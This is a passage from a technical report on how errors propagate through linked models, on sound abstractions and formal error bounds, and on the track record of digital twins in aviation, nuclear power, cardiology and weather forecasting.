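A common cause can also make errors cancel, as tuning does in climate models. Suppose the rainfall is one unit too high, which raises the river level by 4, and a modeler tunes the river model to give levels 4 units too low. Only the damage model's error of one unit remains. If someone later installs a perfect rainfall model, the chain becomes much less accurate, because nothing offsets the river model's error of −4. That error becomes −20 in the damage, and the total is about 20 units wrong.

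Feedback removes the natural end of the chain. Suppose that the predicted damage affects the first model's input, and that the first model has a gain of $L_1$ for that input. The final error then contributes to itself:

$$E \le 26 + L_1L_2L_3E, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E \le \frac{26}{1 - L_1L_2L_3}.$$

With $L_1 = 0.025$, the loop gain $L_1L_2L_3$ is 0.5 and the bound doubles to 52. With $L_1 = 0.045$ the bound is 260, and at $L_1 = 0.05$ there is no bound. The real error may be much smaller, because feedback that opposes a change also reduces errors. The bound does not account for this because it uses only the size of each gain, not its sign.

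### Estimating the uncertainty of the output

Worst-case gains are often too pessimistic. For example, damage behind a flood wall is zero until the river overtops the wall, and then it jumps. The gain at that point is enormous, but most floods never reach it. Engineers therefore often estimate how likely different errors are instead of bounding them.

In *Monte Carlo sampling*, the engineer draws the uncertain inputs at random from a probability distribution that includes any correlations between them, runs the whole chain, and repeats this many times. The results give estimates of the average, the spread and the probability of exceeding any threshold. If the output has a standard deviation of 20.6, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of about 2.1, and 10,000 runs reduce it to 0.21. This accuracy doesn't depend on the number of inputs. But the runs can still miss rare events, as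 offline tests of learned forces do.

*Polynomial expansions*, or "polynomial chaos", need fewer runs when the output varies smoothly. Despite the name, they have nothing to do with chaotic systems. For one input $\xi$ with a standard normal distribution, the engineer fits

$$Y \approx c_0 + c_1\xi + c_2(\xi^2 - 1).$$

The average is then $c_0$ and the variance is $c_1^2 + 2c_2^2$. With several inputs, the coefficients also show how much of the variance each input causes. The method works poorly near jumps, such as the top of a flood wall. The number of terms also grows quickly with the number of inputs, and a third-degree expansion has 20 terms for three inputs and 1,771 terms for 20 inputs.

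*Multifidelity estimation* combines a few runs of an expensive model with many runs of a cheap one. The engineer runs both on the same few inputs, then uses the extra cheap runs to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar Y_{\text{expensive}} + \alpha\big(\bar Y_{\text{cheap, many}} - \bar Y_{\text{cheap, few}}\big).$$

With the best choice of $\alpha$ and plenty of fast-model runs, the variance of the estimate falls to $1 - \rho^2$ times what the slow-model runs would give alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models. At a correlation of 0.95, each slow-model run reduces the variance as much as about ten would without the fast model. Even a badly biased fast model doesn't bias the estimate, as long as $\alpha$ is fixed in advance. However, the estimate converges to the slow model's answer, which may be wrong.

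All three methods propagate uncertainty through the equations they are given. If those equations leave out a process, the results from every run can agree closely and still be wrong.

### Model discrepancy

In *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan added a term for the error that remains even with the best parameters. In a common simplified form, their equation is

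$$y(x) = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is a measurement under conditions $x$, $\eta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The term $\delta(x)$ is the *model discrepancy*. The method takes in measurements, model runs, and prior assumptions about the parameters and the discrepancy. It gives probability distributions for both, and predictions that allow for error in the model.

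Its weakness is that the data often can't separate the parameters from the discrepancy. Suppose the true relation is $y = 2x - 0.1x^2$ and the model is $y = \theta x$. Fitting the model alone to exact measurements at $x = 1$, 2, 3 and 4 gives $\theta = 1.67$, although the true slope at zero is 2. Repeating the same measurements would only increase confidence in the wrong value. With a discrepancy term $\delta$, both $\theta = 2$ with $\delta = -0.1x^2$ and $\theta = 1.5$ with $\delta = 0.5x - 0.1x^2$ fit perfectly. Choosing between them requires outside knowledge, such as a separate measurement of the slope at zero.

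Extrapolation is harder still. At $x = 10$ the true value is 10, but the fitted model alone predicts 16.7. Kennedy and O'Hagan represent the discrepancy as a smooth random function, and far from the data the estimated discrepancy usually returns to its prior average, often zero. The uncertainty range widens there, but its width comes mainly from the prior assumptions.

### From climate to river flow and flood damage

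In *Quantifying uncertainty sources in an ensemble of hydrological climate-impact projections* (2013), Thomas Bosshard and colleagues predicted the flow of the Alpine Rhine in Switzerland by linking climate models, statistical methods for correcting their output, and hydrological models. They ran different combinations of these to measure how much each of the three stages contributed to the variance of the predictions.

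Climate models generally caused most of the variance in summer and autumn. In winter and spring, the statistical corrections and the hydrological models contributed more and sometimes dominated. No stage was negligible. About 5 to 40 percent of the variance came from interactions, where the effect of changing one model depended on which others were in the chain. The analysis measures only differences among the chosen models, so it would not reveal a fault they all share.

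Hans de Moel and Jeroen Aerts studied the last part of such a chain in *Effect of uncertainty in land use, damage models and inundation depth on flood damage estimates* (2011). For an area in the Netherlands, they assumed an uncertainty of about 25 centimetres in water depth and compared different land-use maps and damage models. The damage estimates were uncertain by a factor of five to six in total. The value of the property and the curves that convert depth into damage each contributed a factor of about two, more than the depth did. The later steps here are so uncertain that better damage data would help more than better flood depths, whereas in the three-model example the first error dominates because all the models are equally accurate.

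De Moel and Aerts found that percentage changes in flood damage were much more certain than the absolute amounts. If a damage curve gives twice the true cost both before and after a change in flood risk, the percentage change is still correct.

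## When a coarse model soundly bounds a fine one

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose a machine has two working states, 1 and 2, and a failed state, 3, which it never leaves. In each step, it fails with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.3 from state 2. A coarse model merges states 1 and 2 into one state, "working", which needs its own failure probability.

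No single failure probability per step is right in general. Using the average, 0.2, gives an 89 percent chance of failure within ten steps. The true chance depends on how the machine moves between states 1 and 2, which the coarse model leaves out. If the machine is equally likely to start in either state, the chance is 81 percent if it never switches and 90 percent if it switches after every step. A coarse model that keeps the whole range from 0.1 to 0.3 gives a range of 65 to 97 percent. This is much less precise, but it contains the true chance for every starting state and every pattern of switching.

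### When merging states is exact

Merging loses nothing if all the states in a group have the same total probability of jumping to each of the other groups. Mathematicians call such a grouping *lumpable*. If states 1 and 2 both failed with probability 0.2, for example, the merged chain would give the exact chance of failure from any starting state.

*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (Michel and Siegle, 2024) distinguishes this *ordinary* lumpability from *exact* lumpability, which concerns incoming jumps. For any two states in the same group, the probabilities of jumping into them from the members of any one group must add up to the same total. The original machine meets this condition if, after every step it survives, it is equally likely to be in state 1 or state 2. The probabilities of jumping into each state then add up to 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8. If the machine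 is also equally likely to start in either state, the average of 0.2 is exactly right at every step.

Most groupings satisfy neither condition, so Michel and Siegle bound the error. They compare two ways of taking one step. The first moves in the coarse chain and then spreads the result over the fine states, while the second spreads first and then moves in the fine chain. Let $\tau$ be the largest total difference between the two results. If the starting probabilities are right, the total error after $k$ steps is at most $k\tau$.

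For the machine that never switches, the coarse chain predicts a probability of 0.4 for each working state after one step, while the correct values are 0.45 and 0.35, so $\tau$ is 0.1. A sharper version of the bound weights each step's error by the probability that the machine is still working. It limits the error in the ten-step chance of failure to 22 percentage points, and the actual error is 8. The bound is useful, but calculating $\tau$ requires the probabilities of the full chain. Michel and Siegle also describe efficiently finding groupings with no error as an open problem.

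### Sound abstraction

Keeping the range from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the merged chain a *sound abstraction*. In general, a modeler establishes soundness by specifying which coarse states represent each fine state, then checking that whenever the fine system can move from $x$ to $x'$, every coarse state that represents $x$ can move to one that represents $x'$. The coarse model can then follow every path of the fine one. The fine system is safe if every coarse state that represents an unsafe fine state is also unsafe, and no coarse path reaches an unsafe coarse state.

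Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition in a footnote to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Every result of taking a fine step and then translating into coarse states must also be a result of translating first and then taking a coarse step. The range meets this condition, but the average doesn't, because a step from state 2 leads to failure more often than the coarse model allows.

The guarantee works in only one direction. The coarse model may contain a path to failure that the fine system lacks, so failing to prove safety doesn't show that the system is dangerous. *Compositional Synthesis of Finite Abstractions for Networks of Systems* (Swikir and Zamani, 2018) contrasts sound abstractions with *complete* ones, whose behaviours approximately match those of the fine system in both directions. If no controller works on a complete abstraction, none works on the fine system.

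A coarse model can safely overstate what the environment can do, but not what the controller can do. If it lets an autopilot move a flap faster than the real motor can, a proof based on it doesn't apply to the real aircraft. Swikir and Zamani therefore require that for every control action in the coarse model, the real system has some action whose possible outcomes are all approximately permitted by the coarse model.

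For random systems with continuous variables, software can divide the possible states into cells and calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. The result is an *interval Markov chain*, or an *interval Markov decision process* (interval MDP) if it includes control actions. The gap between the final upper and lower probabilities measures the precision lost to the abstraction. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), which compares such tools, averages this gap over all cells. In the benchmarks of *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025), simulated success rates were consistently closer to the upper bound, so the guaranteed lower bound was pessimistic.

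The number of cells limits this approach. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 1,000 cells for three variables and 100 trillion for 14. *IMPaCT* (Wooding and Lavaei, 2024) spreads the work over many processors and analyses a 7-variable building system and one case with 14 variables.

### Approximate bisimulation

Exact matching rarely simplifies a continuous system much, because the slightest difference breaks it. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, allow a tolerance $\delta$. They look for a relation between the states of two systems in which every related pair meets three conditions:

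1. The outputs of the two systems differ by at most $\delta$.
2. For every move of the first system, the second has a move that leads to another related pair.
3. For every move of the second system, the first has such a move.

If every starting state of each system also has a related starting state in the other, the systems are *approximately bisimilar*. Without the third condition, the relation is an *approximate simulation*, which is a sound abstraction with a tolerance.

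Every state the fine system can reach then lies within $\delta$ of a state the coarse system can reach. So the fine system is safe if the coarse one always stays more than $\delta$ away from the unsafe states, as *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) explains.

Girard and Pappas find a suitable relation using a *bisimulation function* $V$, which assigns a number to each pair of states. $V$ must be at least as large as the difference between the outputs. For every move of either system, the other must have a move that keeps $V$ from rising. The starting value of $V$ then bounds the difference for all time.

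As an example, let the fine system have the output $x + y$, where

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + g(t), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -100y,$$

and let the coarse system have the output $\hat x$, with $d\hat x/dt = -\hat x + g(t)$. A suitable function is

$$V = |x - \hat x| + |y|.$$

The input $g$ affects $x$ and $\hat x$ equally, so it cancels in their difference, and both terms of $V$ can only shrink. If $x = \hat x$ at the start and $y$ is at most 0.1 in size, the outputs never differ by more than 0.1, whatever $g$ is.

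Girard and Pappas tested the method on a linear system with 100 variables. A coarse model with six variables had too large an error to prove safety, but one with ten variables proved it. On a 700-megahertz Pentium 3 computer, the ten-variable proof took about 4 seconds, including calculating the tolerance, while calculating the reachable states of the full system took 51 seconds. If the system had stayed farther from the unsafe states, six variables might have been enough, so a generous safety margin also makes verification easier. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Constrained Linear Systems* (2007) describes a Matlab toolbox, MATISSE, that calculates the tolerance between a linear system and a smaller version of it.

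### One-step errors that fade or grow

Many coarse models add a small new error at every step, for example by rounding the state to the nearest point on a grid. As in a chain of models, the gain of each step determines whether earlier errors fade or grow. With a new error of at most 0.01 per step and a gain of 0.9, an error that starts at zero stays below 0.1 forever. With a gain of 1.1, it can reach 11.6 after 50 steps. To keep it below 0.1 for those 50 steps, the new error per step would have to be about 116 times smaller. If that error is proportional to the grid spacing, a three-dimensional grid would need about 1.6 million times as many cells.

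Swikir and Zamani therefore build their grids for systems that a controller can make stable, so differences between runs shrink over time. In an uncontrolled chaotic system, these differences grow, so no useful tolerance can hold for the detailed state beyond the prediction horizon.

### Small-gain conditions

In a network, each component receives inputs from other components, which have their own errors. As with feedback in the chain of flood models, the error bound for a loop is finite only if the product of the gains around it is less than 1.

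A *small-gain condition* requires something similar for every loop in the network. When it holds, the components interact too weakly to amplify one another's errors, according to *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (2015). One gain can exceed 1 if the others in its loop are small enough.

When errors add up, a large network can have a large total error even if every component is accurate. Swikir and Zamani avoid this by bounding each component's error by the larger of two numbers: its own error $\varepsilon$, or a gain $\gamma$ times the largest error among the others. If $E$ is the largest error in the network, then

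$$E \le \max(\varepsilon,\ \gamma E).$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, $E$ can't exceed $\varepsilon$, however many components there are. Swikir and Zamani used their method to design controllers that keep every room at a comfortable temperature in a circular building with 1,000 rooms. A single grid with ten temperatures per room would need 10<sup>1000</sup> cells, while a separate grid for each room brings the total to 10,000. The method still requires the combined influence of a room's neighbours to be weak.

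### Assume-guarantee reasoning and Lyapunov functions

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* combines components using guarantees about each one's outputs that hold under assumptions about its inputs. Suppose room A stays between 18 and 22 degrees as long as room B is between 15 and 25, and the same holds with the rooms swapped. Each room's guaranteed range lies inside the range assumed for it by the other, so if both rooms start between 18 and 22 degrees, they stay there.

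The argument proceeds one time step at a time, so it is not circular. The current temperatures satisfy both assumptions, so both guarantees hold at the next step, and so on. The argument requires each component's output to depend only on its present state. If the output also depended on the present input, the two components could form an algebraic loop like the one between the panel and the water.

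Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, put this reasoning into a general algebraic form. Under their composition rule, the whole system meets its guarantee if every component meets its own and the wiring between them ensures that every assumption holds. Under their coarse-graining rule, if a map from fine to coarse states preserves the dynamics, a certificate for the coarse system also gives one for the fine system. The rules apply to discrete machines, some kinds of random system and differential equations.

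For differential equations, Capucci and Myers replace yes-or-no promises with *Lyapunov functions*, which measure how far a system is from equilibrium. Without inputs, the function shrinks towards zero, and a bounded input can only keep it from shrinking all the way. Let $\varphi_A$ and $\varphi_B$ be such functions for two connected systems, with

$$\frac{d\varphi_A}{dt} \le -\varphi_A + 0.5\,\varphi_B, \qquad \frac{d\varphi_B}{dt} \le -\varphi_B + 0.5\,\varphi_A.$$

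Adding the two shows that $\varphi_A + \varphi_B$ shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5, so the connection has used up half of the original rate of 1. If both coefficients were 1 instead of 0.5, the remaining rate would be 0 and the proof would fail. Capucci and Myers call the amount used up the *slack*. Anyone who joins certified systems has to check that enough decay is left.

Their paper is about the algebra, and they leave practical software to future work. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency supported the paper. In the agency's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann plans a common mathematical language in which AI agents and human experts can combine such models and certificates.

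### Networks of random systems

Unbounded noise will eventually exceed any fixed tolerance, so certificates for random systems often give a probability of staying within tolerance for a limited time. *Compositional (In)Finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems* (2018) extends small-gain conditions to networks of such systems. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) also covers *dissipativity* conditions, which track an energy-like quantity as it passes between components and so can account for interactions that cancel.

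Such guarantees weaken over longer time spans. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A property proved for $n$ steps of the model then holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this lower bound is 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000.

### The largest systems

The largest certified systems are linear or consist of many small components. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) splits a linear system into low-dimensional parts to enclose its reachable states. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) verified a much larger system, a model of heat spreading through a solid.

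| Source | Type of system | Variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooding and Lavaei | random | 14 | bounds on probabilities |
| Girard and Pappas | linear | 100, reduced to 10 | tolerance on the output |
| Swikir and Zamani | building with 1,000 rooms | 1,000 | tolerance for the network |
| *Reach Set Approximation* | linear | tens of thousands | enclosure of reachable states |
| Bak and colleagues | linear heat flow | 1 billion | numerical safety check |

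The heat-flow calculation is possible because the safety question involves few of the billion variables. In a linear system, the state at any time is a matrix multiplied by the starting state. For a million variables, that matrix has 10<sup>12</sup> entries and takes up about 8 terabytes. But if safety depends on only a few outputs, or the starting state can vary in only a few ways, most of the matrix is unnecessary. Bak and colleagues calculate only the part they need, running either one simulation per output or one for each way the starting state can vary, whichever requires fewer simulations.

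Bak and colleagues' result isn't strictly a proof, because the software uses ordinary rounded arithmetic and checks safety only at chosen times. Other methods can cover the gaps between those times, but the researchers considered fully rigorous arithmetic infeasible at this scale.

### Why fitted closures rarely come with certificates

A closure fitted by least squares gives one value for each coarse state, roughly the average over the fine states in its training data. A sound closure must give a range that covers every fine state with the same coarse values. In the earlier turbulence example, three flows had the same local conditions but stresses of 1, 3 and 8. The best fit was 4, but a sound closure would have to allow all three.

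Data alone can't establish the range, because the next flow might have a stress of 12. The modeler needs a proven limit on the fine physics, like the bounds on the conductivity of any mixture. Even a proven range can be useless if it widens at every step until the coarse model allows almost any outcome. There are some useful exceptions.

*Reduced-basis* methods solve the full equations for a few settings, such as several conductivities, and combine those solutions to approximate other cases. The software puts each combination back into the full equations and measures the remainder. For stable linear problems, the error is at most the size of the remainder divided by a known constant, as it was for the heated bar. These methods can reduce a model from a million unknowns to a few dozen and still bound the error in each new answer.

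*Interval methods* calculate with ranges instead of single numbers and round every result outwards. The ranges are sound but can grow quickly. Suppose the possible states form a square that rotates by 45 degrees at each step, and the software encloses the result in a new upright square every time. Each enclosure is 1.41 times as wide as the last, so after 20 steps the enclosure is 1,024 times too wide, although the true set of states hasn't grown. Bak and colleagues note that these accumulated overestimates often make rigorous methods fail on large systems.

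In *monotone* systems, raising any starting value never lowers any later value. Heat flow between rooms is monotone, so if 1,000 rooms each start between 18 and 20 degrees, two simulations are enough to bound all their later temperatures, one with every room starting at 18 and one with every room starting at 20. The two ends of the merged Markov chain's range give bounds for the same reason, because a higher failure probability at any step can't lower the chance of having failed by step ten. But if a thermostat cools one room whenever another gets warm, the system is no longer monotone, and the two simulations can miss the true extremes.

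## Digital twins and their record

Few of the linked models that engineers rely on have a proven error bound, but engineers can instead keep comparing a model with the object it describes and correcting it. A *digital twin* is a model of one particular object that people update with that object's data and use to make decisions about it. This definition follows the US National Academies' report *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024; released December 2023). The report also requires that a twin be able to predict beyond the available data. It treats as central a two-way flow of information, in which measurements change the model and the model's predictions change how people or automatic controllers treat the object.

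A digital twin of a wing describes the wing on one aircraft, including its repairs and flight history, whereas an ordinary simulation describes a typical wing of that design. Kobryn (2020), in *The Digital Twin Concept*, notes that conventional analyses assume average or worst-case conditions and that engineers update them only after major changes.

Companies and agencies also use the term "digital twin" for models that do much less. Defense Advancement's *U.S. Air Force to Develop Digital Twin of F-16 Aircraft* describes a four-year project to take apart and scan two F-16 fighters in order to build a full-scale 3D model. Such a model is useful for making spare parts, but it does not predict anything by itself. The National Academies committee heard repeatedly that there is more publicity about digital twins than evidence of their success.

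### The updating loop

An invented example shows how the loop works. Suppose a crack in a wing fitting becomes critical when it is 10 millimetres long. The model predicts that the crack is now 2.0 millimetres long, with a standard error of 0.6. An inspector measures 2.5 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.3. *State estimation* combines the two, giving more weight to the more accurate one:

$$\hat x = x_{\text{model}} + K\,(x_{\text{measured}} - x_{\text{model}}), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{measured}}^2}.$$

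Here $K$ is 0.8, so the new estimate is 2.4 millimetres, with a standard error of 0.27.

The next step is prediction. If the crack doubles in length every 1,000 flight hours, it will reach 10 millimetres after about 2,060 hours. The engineer then makes a decision, such as scheduling the next inspection at half that time, 1,030 hours. By then the crack should be 4.9 millimetres long. Suppose the inspector measures 6.0 millimetres. If faster growth explains the whole difference, the crack doubles every 780 hours and has about 570 hours left, not 1,030.

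But the crack may have been 2.9 millimetres long at the first inspection and have grown at the expected rate, which would leave about 740 hours. The two measurements can't show which explanation is right, so an updated model can match all its data and still predict the future incorrectly. Good decisions can also remove the evidence needed to check a prediction, because if the engineer replaces the fitting, nobody finds out when it would have broken.

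### Aircraft structures

NASA and the US Air Force started with a far more ambitious idea. The National Academies quote an early NASA definition that describes a twin as "ultra-realistic" and possibly covering propulsion, life support and thermal protection. *The Digital Twin Paradigm for Future NASA and U.S. Air Force Vehicles* argued that existing methods would probably fail for future vehicles, which would be lighter and carry heavier loads. In 2011, Air Force engineers and a university colleague imagined an aircraft delivered in 2025 with a structural model that had a trillion variables and included the microstructure of the metal. A supercomputer would simulate each hour of flight in an hour.

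Actual models are much coarser. *Digital Engineering for Improved Aircraft Structural Integrity Program Execution* (Babish, 2023) describes one upgrade, from a whole-aircraft model with elements 15 centimetres wide to one with elements 2.5 centimetres wide.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's own programme settled on the narrower question of when each aircraft needs its next structural inspection. Conventional methods apply the same safety factors to a whole fleet, although a training aircraft and one at a forward base fly very differently. Fatigue cracks take thousands of flight hours to grow, so the laboratory tested the idea indoors on full-size wings, applying the loads of 200 simulated flights per working week. Wang, Asher and colleagues (2017), in *Airframe Digital Twin Spiral 1*, prepared two fighter wings for this experiment. Before it began, they made baseline predictions for chosen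 locations, including the probability of failure on a single flight. Inspectors would then check the wings at regular intervals and feed the results into the model.

This is a good prospective test, but the plan and Kobryn's account were both written before it finished, so neither gives a result. *On the Development of the Structural Digital Twin* reports that flight tests of a drone confirmed its digital twin's predictions of crack growth, but that is the developers' own assessment.

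The Air Force has a longer record with a simpler kind of twin. It tracks the loads on each aircraft and adjusts that aircraft's inspection dates to match, which Babish counts as a digital twin effort. The inspection rules grew out of failures. Until the 1970s, engineers tested a full-size airframe to find its fatigue life and divided the result by a safety factor. An F-111 crashed in December 1969 and an F-5 in April 1970, both far short of the lives calculated this way.

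Engineers now assume that a flaw is already present, calculate how long it would take to grow to a critical size, and inspect at half that time. Inspectors will therefore reach the crack in time even if it grows almost twice as fast as predicted, provided the initial flaw was no larger than assumed. Structural failures now destroy about three Air Force aircraft per ten million flight hours, roughly a tenth of the rate for all non-combat causes. Inspections, repairs and physical tests contributed to this record along with the models. Babish doesn't expect analysis to replace most full-scale ground and flight testing in the medium term, although it may soon be enough for static strength, especially in expendable aircraft.

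### Nuclear reactors

Reactor operators have compared predictions with measurements for decades. Before each fuel cycle, engineers predict the core's *reactivity*, or how far it is from a steady chain reaction, and how this will change as the fuel burns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants require the measured value to stay within 1 percent of the prediction. Operators check this after refuelling and then after every 31 days' worth of full-power operation. Early in the cycle, they may adjust the predictions to match the measurements. If the difference later exceeds 1 percent, they must re-evaluate the core and set any restrictions it needs within seven days, or shut the reactor down.

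This is effectively a digital twin, though it isn't called one, and the plant operator checks it under a regulator's rules. But a single number for the whole core can be right even when the predicted power in individual fuel rods is wrong.

More detailed simulations have less of a public record. A US research consortium led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory built VERA, which links models of neutrons, cooling water and fuel. The developers compared its results with measurements from the two Watts Bar reactors in Tennessee, including the startup of the second in 2016, and reported good agreement. The plant's owner supplied the measurements, but the developers judged the agreement themselves. Much of the comparison also covered fuel cycles that had already finished, which is an easier test than predicting future ones.

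Accident models are harder still to test, because no operator will drain a working reactor of coolant to check one. Modelers have to extrapolate from experiments in smaller facilities to the real plant. US rules require the metal around the fuel to stay below 1,204 °C when a reactor loses coolant. An applicant may use a realistic model, but has to account for its uncertainty and show a high probability that the temperature will stay below the limit.

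### Heart models for planning treatment

Ventricular tachycardia is a dangerously fast heartbeat that often arises when an electrical wave circles through scarred muscle. Doctors treat it by *ablation*, which destroys the small areas of tissue that keep the wave circling. To plan the ablation, researchers build a model of the patient's heart from an MRI scan, simulate electrical waves in it and look for places where a wave gets trapped. The model takes the shape of the heart and its scars from the patient, but the electrical properties of its cells are usually averages from other hearts.

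*Personalized Heart Digital Twins Detect Substrate Abnormalities in Scar-Dependent Ventricular Tachycardia* (Waight, Prakosa and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with electrical maps that doctors recorded inside patients' hearts. The models identified 21 of the 26 zones where the signal slowed. This was not a fully independent check, because the team included Natalia Trayanova, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins develops these models.

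A clinical trial then used the models to guide treatment. epocrates' *Digital twin heart shows promising results in arrhythmia ablation* (2026), a synopsis of the trial paper, reports that doctors at one centre treated ten patients and could not trigger the arrhythmia in any of them at the end of the procedure. It adds that the arrhythmia returns in about 40 percent of patients after standard treatment.

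These two figures measure different things, because a patient whose arrhythmia doctors can't trigger in the operating room may still have another episode months later. Ten successes out of ten are also compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent. Johns Hopkins University, which developed the twins, therefore claimed too much when it headlined its press release *Digital twin hearts deliver 100% success in arrhythmia trial*. Still, this was a prospective test on real patients, and the result is promising enough to justify a larger trial with a control group.

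A model built from one scan for one procedure also meets only half of the National Academies' definition of a digital twin. It would meet the other half only if doctors updated it with measurements made during or after treatment.

### Weather forecasts and Destination Earth

Weather forecasting has the strongest record of any field that continually corrects its models with new observations. Forecast centres do this several times a day and compare each forecast with the weather that follows, a check that anyone with weather observations can also make. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer et al., 2015) reported that forecasts had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was about as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

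Destination Earth, a European Commission programme, aims to build a digital replica of the planet. ECMWF, the European weather centre, runs the programme's first two twins. One produces daily forecasts of extreme weather on a global grid of about 4.4 kilometres, starting from conditions that ECMWF's ordinary forecasting system has estimated. Its forecasts are easy to check, but ECMWF and its partners have done most of the checking. They report better forecasts of local features such as mountain winds and the strength of tropical cyclones.

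The other twin simulates the climate of the coming decades with kilometre-scale models. Its developers can compare its simulation of the past with observations, but they can't check its projections for the 2040s until then. It is also closer to an ordinary simulation, because new observations don't continually correct its projections.

### How a regulator judges a model

Regulators judge whether a model is good enough for a stated use, not whether it is accurate in general. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its approach for medical devices in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The applicant first states the question the model will help answer and the model's *context of use*, meaning the exact role it will play. The applicant then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the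 model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk requires stronger evidence, and that evidence should come from conditions close to the intended use.

The FDA had already accepted one model for a narrow use in 2008. Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padova had built a simulator of type 1 diabetes with 300 virtual patients, and the FDA allowed developers of automatic insulin pumps to test their control algorithms on it instead of on animals. The simulator strongly influenced the decision to begin human trials, but doctors would supervise those trials closely, so an error was unlikely to do lasting harm. Using the same simulator to set a patient's insulin dose at home would require much stronger evidence.

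The FDA approved an investigational device study of the heart models. The approval covered testing the models on patients under the trial's conditions, and routine use would need further evidence.

### What the working twins have in common

The most dependable digital twins are used to answer a narrow question and receive new data often. They operate mostly under conditions people have already tested, and someone has planned what to do when a prediction is wrong.

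| Question | New data | Tested conditions | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does this aircraft need inspection? | loads from flights, periodic inspections | known types of crack in known parts | inspect at half the predicted time |
| Does the reactor core match its prediction? | about monthly | normal operation | re-evaluate or shut down |
| What will the weather be this week? | several times a day | decades of daily forecasts | issue a new forecast within hours |
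| Where should doctors ablate this heart? | one scan before treatment | small groups of patients | try to trigger the arrhythmia before finishing |

The fallback matters most for rare events, because frequent data mostly describe ordinary conditions. A million measurements from calm flights may provide no evidence of a twin's accuracy in the worst gust of the aircraft's life. The National Academies list better treatment of extreme events as a research need.

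### Validating a twin made of many models

The National Academies regard combining digital twins of components as a bottleneck in building twins of complex systems. The component models may differ in detail and make conflicting assumptions, and researchers lack good methods for estimating the uncertainty of the combined model. Many applications also need predictions beyond the data, where learned components are least reliable. There is also a gap between the scales a computer can simulate and those that matter for a decision. Their committee found no common standards for reporting how well a model has been validated.

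Updating a digital twin makes it harder to validate, because each change produces a slightly different model. If a twin has six components and each gets a new version twice a year, the assembled model changes 12 times a year. By the end of a six-month test, the model would have changed about six times. The committee therefore calls for validation that continues throughout the twin's life, and says researchers still have to establish how much of it can be automated.

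Work from 2025 and 2026 has partly closed these gaps. The FMI standard gained a layer for network communication, Rodenberg and Uekermann made the exchange between solvers more accurate, and Capucci and Myers developed rules for combining guarantees about components. None of this work estimates the error of a whole twin built from imperfect models of a real object.

In a December 2025 report on how the Defense Department tests new weapons, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the policies covering most of the department's spending on weapon systems largely omitted the practices GAO recommends. These practices include testing early and repeatedly and using digital twins.

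## Whether higher-level laws can be derived from lower-level ones

Robert Hooke published his law of stretching in 1678, more than two centuries before physicists agreed that atoms exist. Engineers trust it because it passes tests, not because anyone first derived it from the behavior of atoms. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether such laws follow from lower-level laws, and about how much it matters if nobody has shown that they do.

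### Nagel's bridging definitions

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the philosopher Ernest Nagel described *reduction* as logical derivation. A coarse theory reduces to a fine one if its laws follow from the fine theory's laws. The coarse laws usually contain terms that the fine theory lacks, so the derivation also needs *bridge laws*, which define those terms or connect them to the fine theory's terms.

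The standard example is the gas law. Suppose $N$ molecules of mass $m$ fly around a cube with sides of length $L$. A molecule moving at speed $v_x$ towards one wall hits it once every $2L/v_x$ seconds and transfers momentum $2mv_x$ each time, so it exerts an average force of $mv_x^2/L$. Adding up the molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives

$$pV = \tfrac13 N m\langle v^2\rangle,$$

where $p$ is the pressure, $V$ is the volume and $\langle v^2\rangle$ is the average squared speed. Temperature doesn't appear in this equation. The bridge law $\tfrac12 m\langle v^2\rangle = \tfrac32 k_BT$ brings it in, and the result is the familiar $pV = Nk_BT$.

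Critics pointed out that a derivation often yields a slightly different law from the original. In Galileo's law, a falling body has constant acceleration, whereas in Newton's theory the acceleration grows as the body approaches the Earth, by 0.03 percent over a fall of one kilometre. Newton's theory therefore strictly contradicts Galileo's law, but it also explains why the law works and how far off it is. That is more useful to anyone relying on the law than an exact derivation with no error estimate.

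### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but argued in "More Is Different" (1972) that knowing those laws does not imply being able to reconstruct the world from them.

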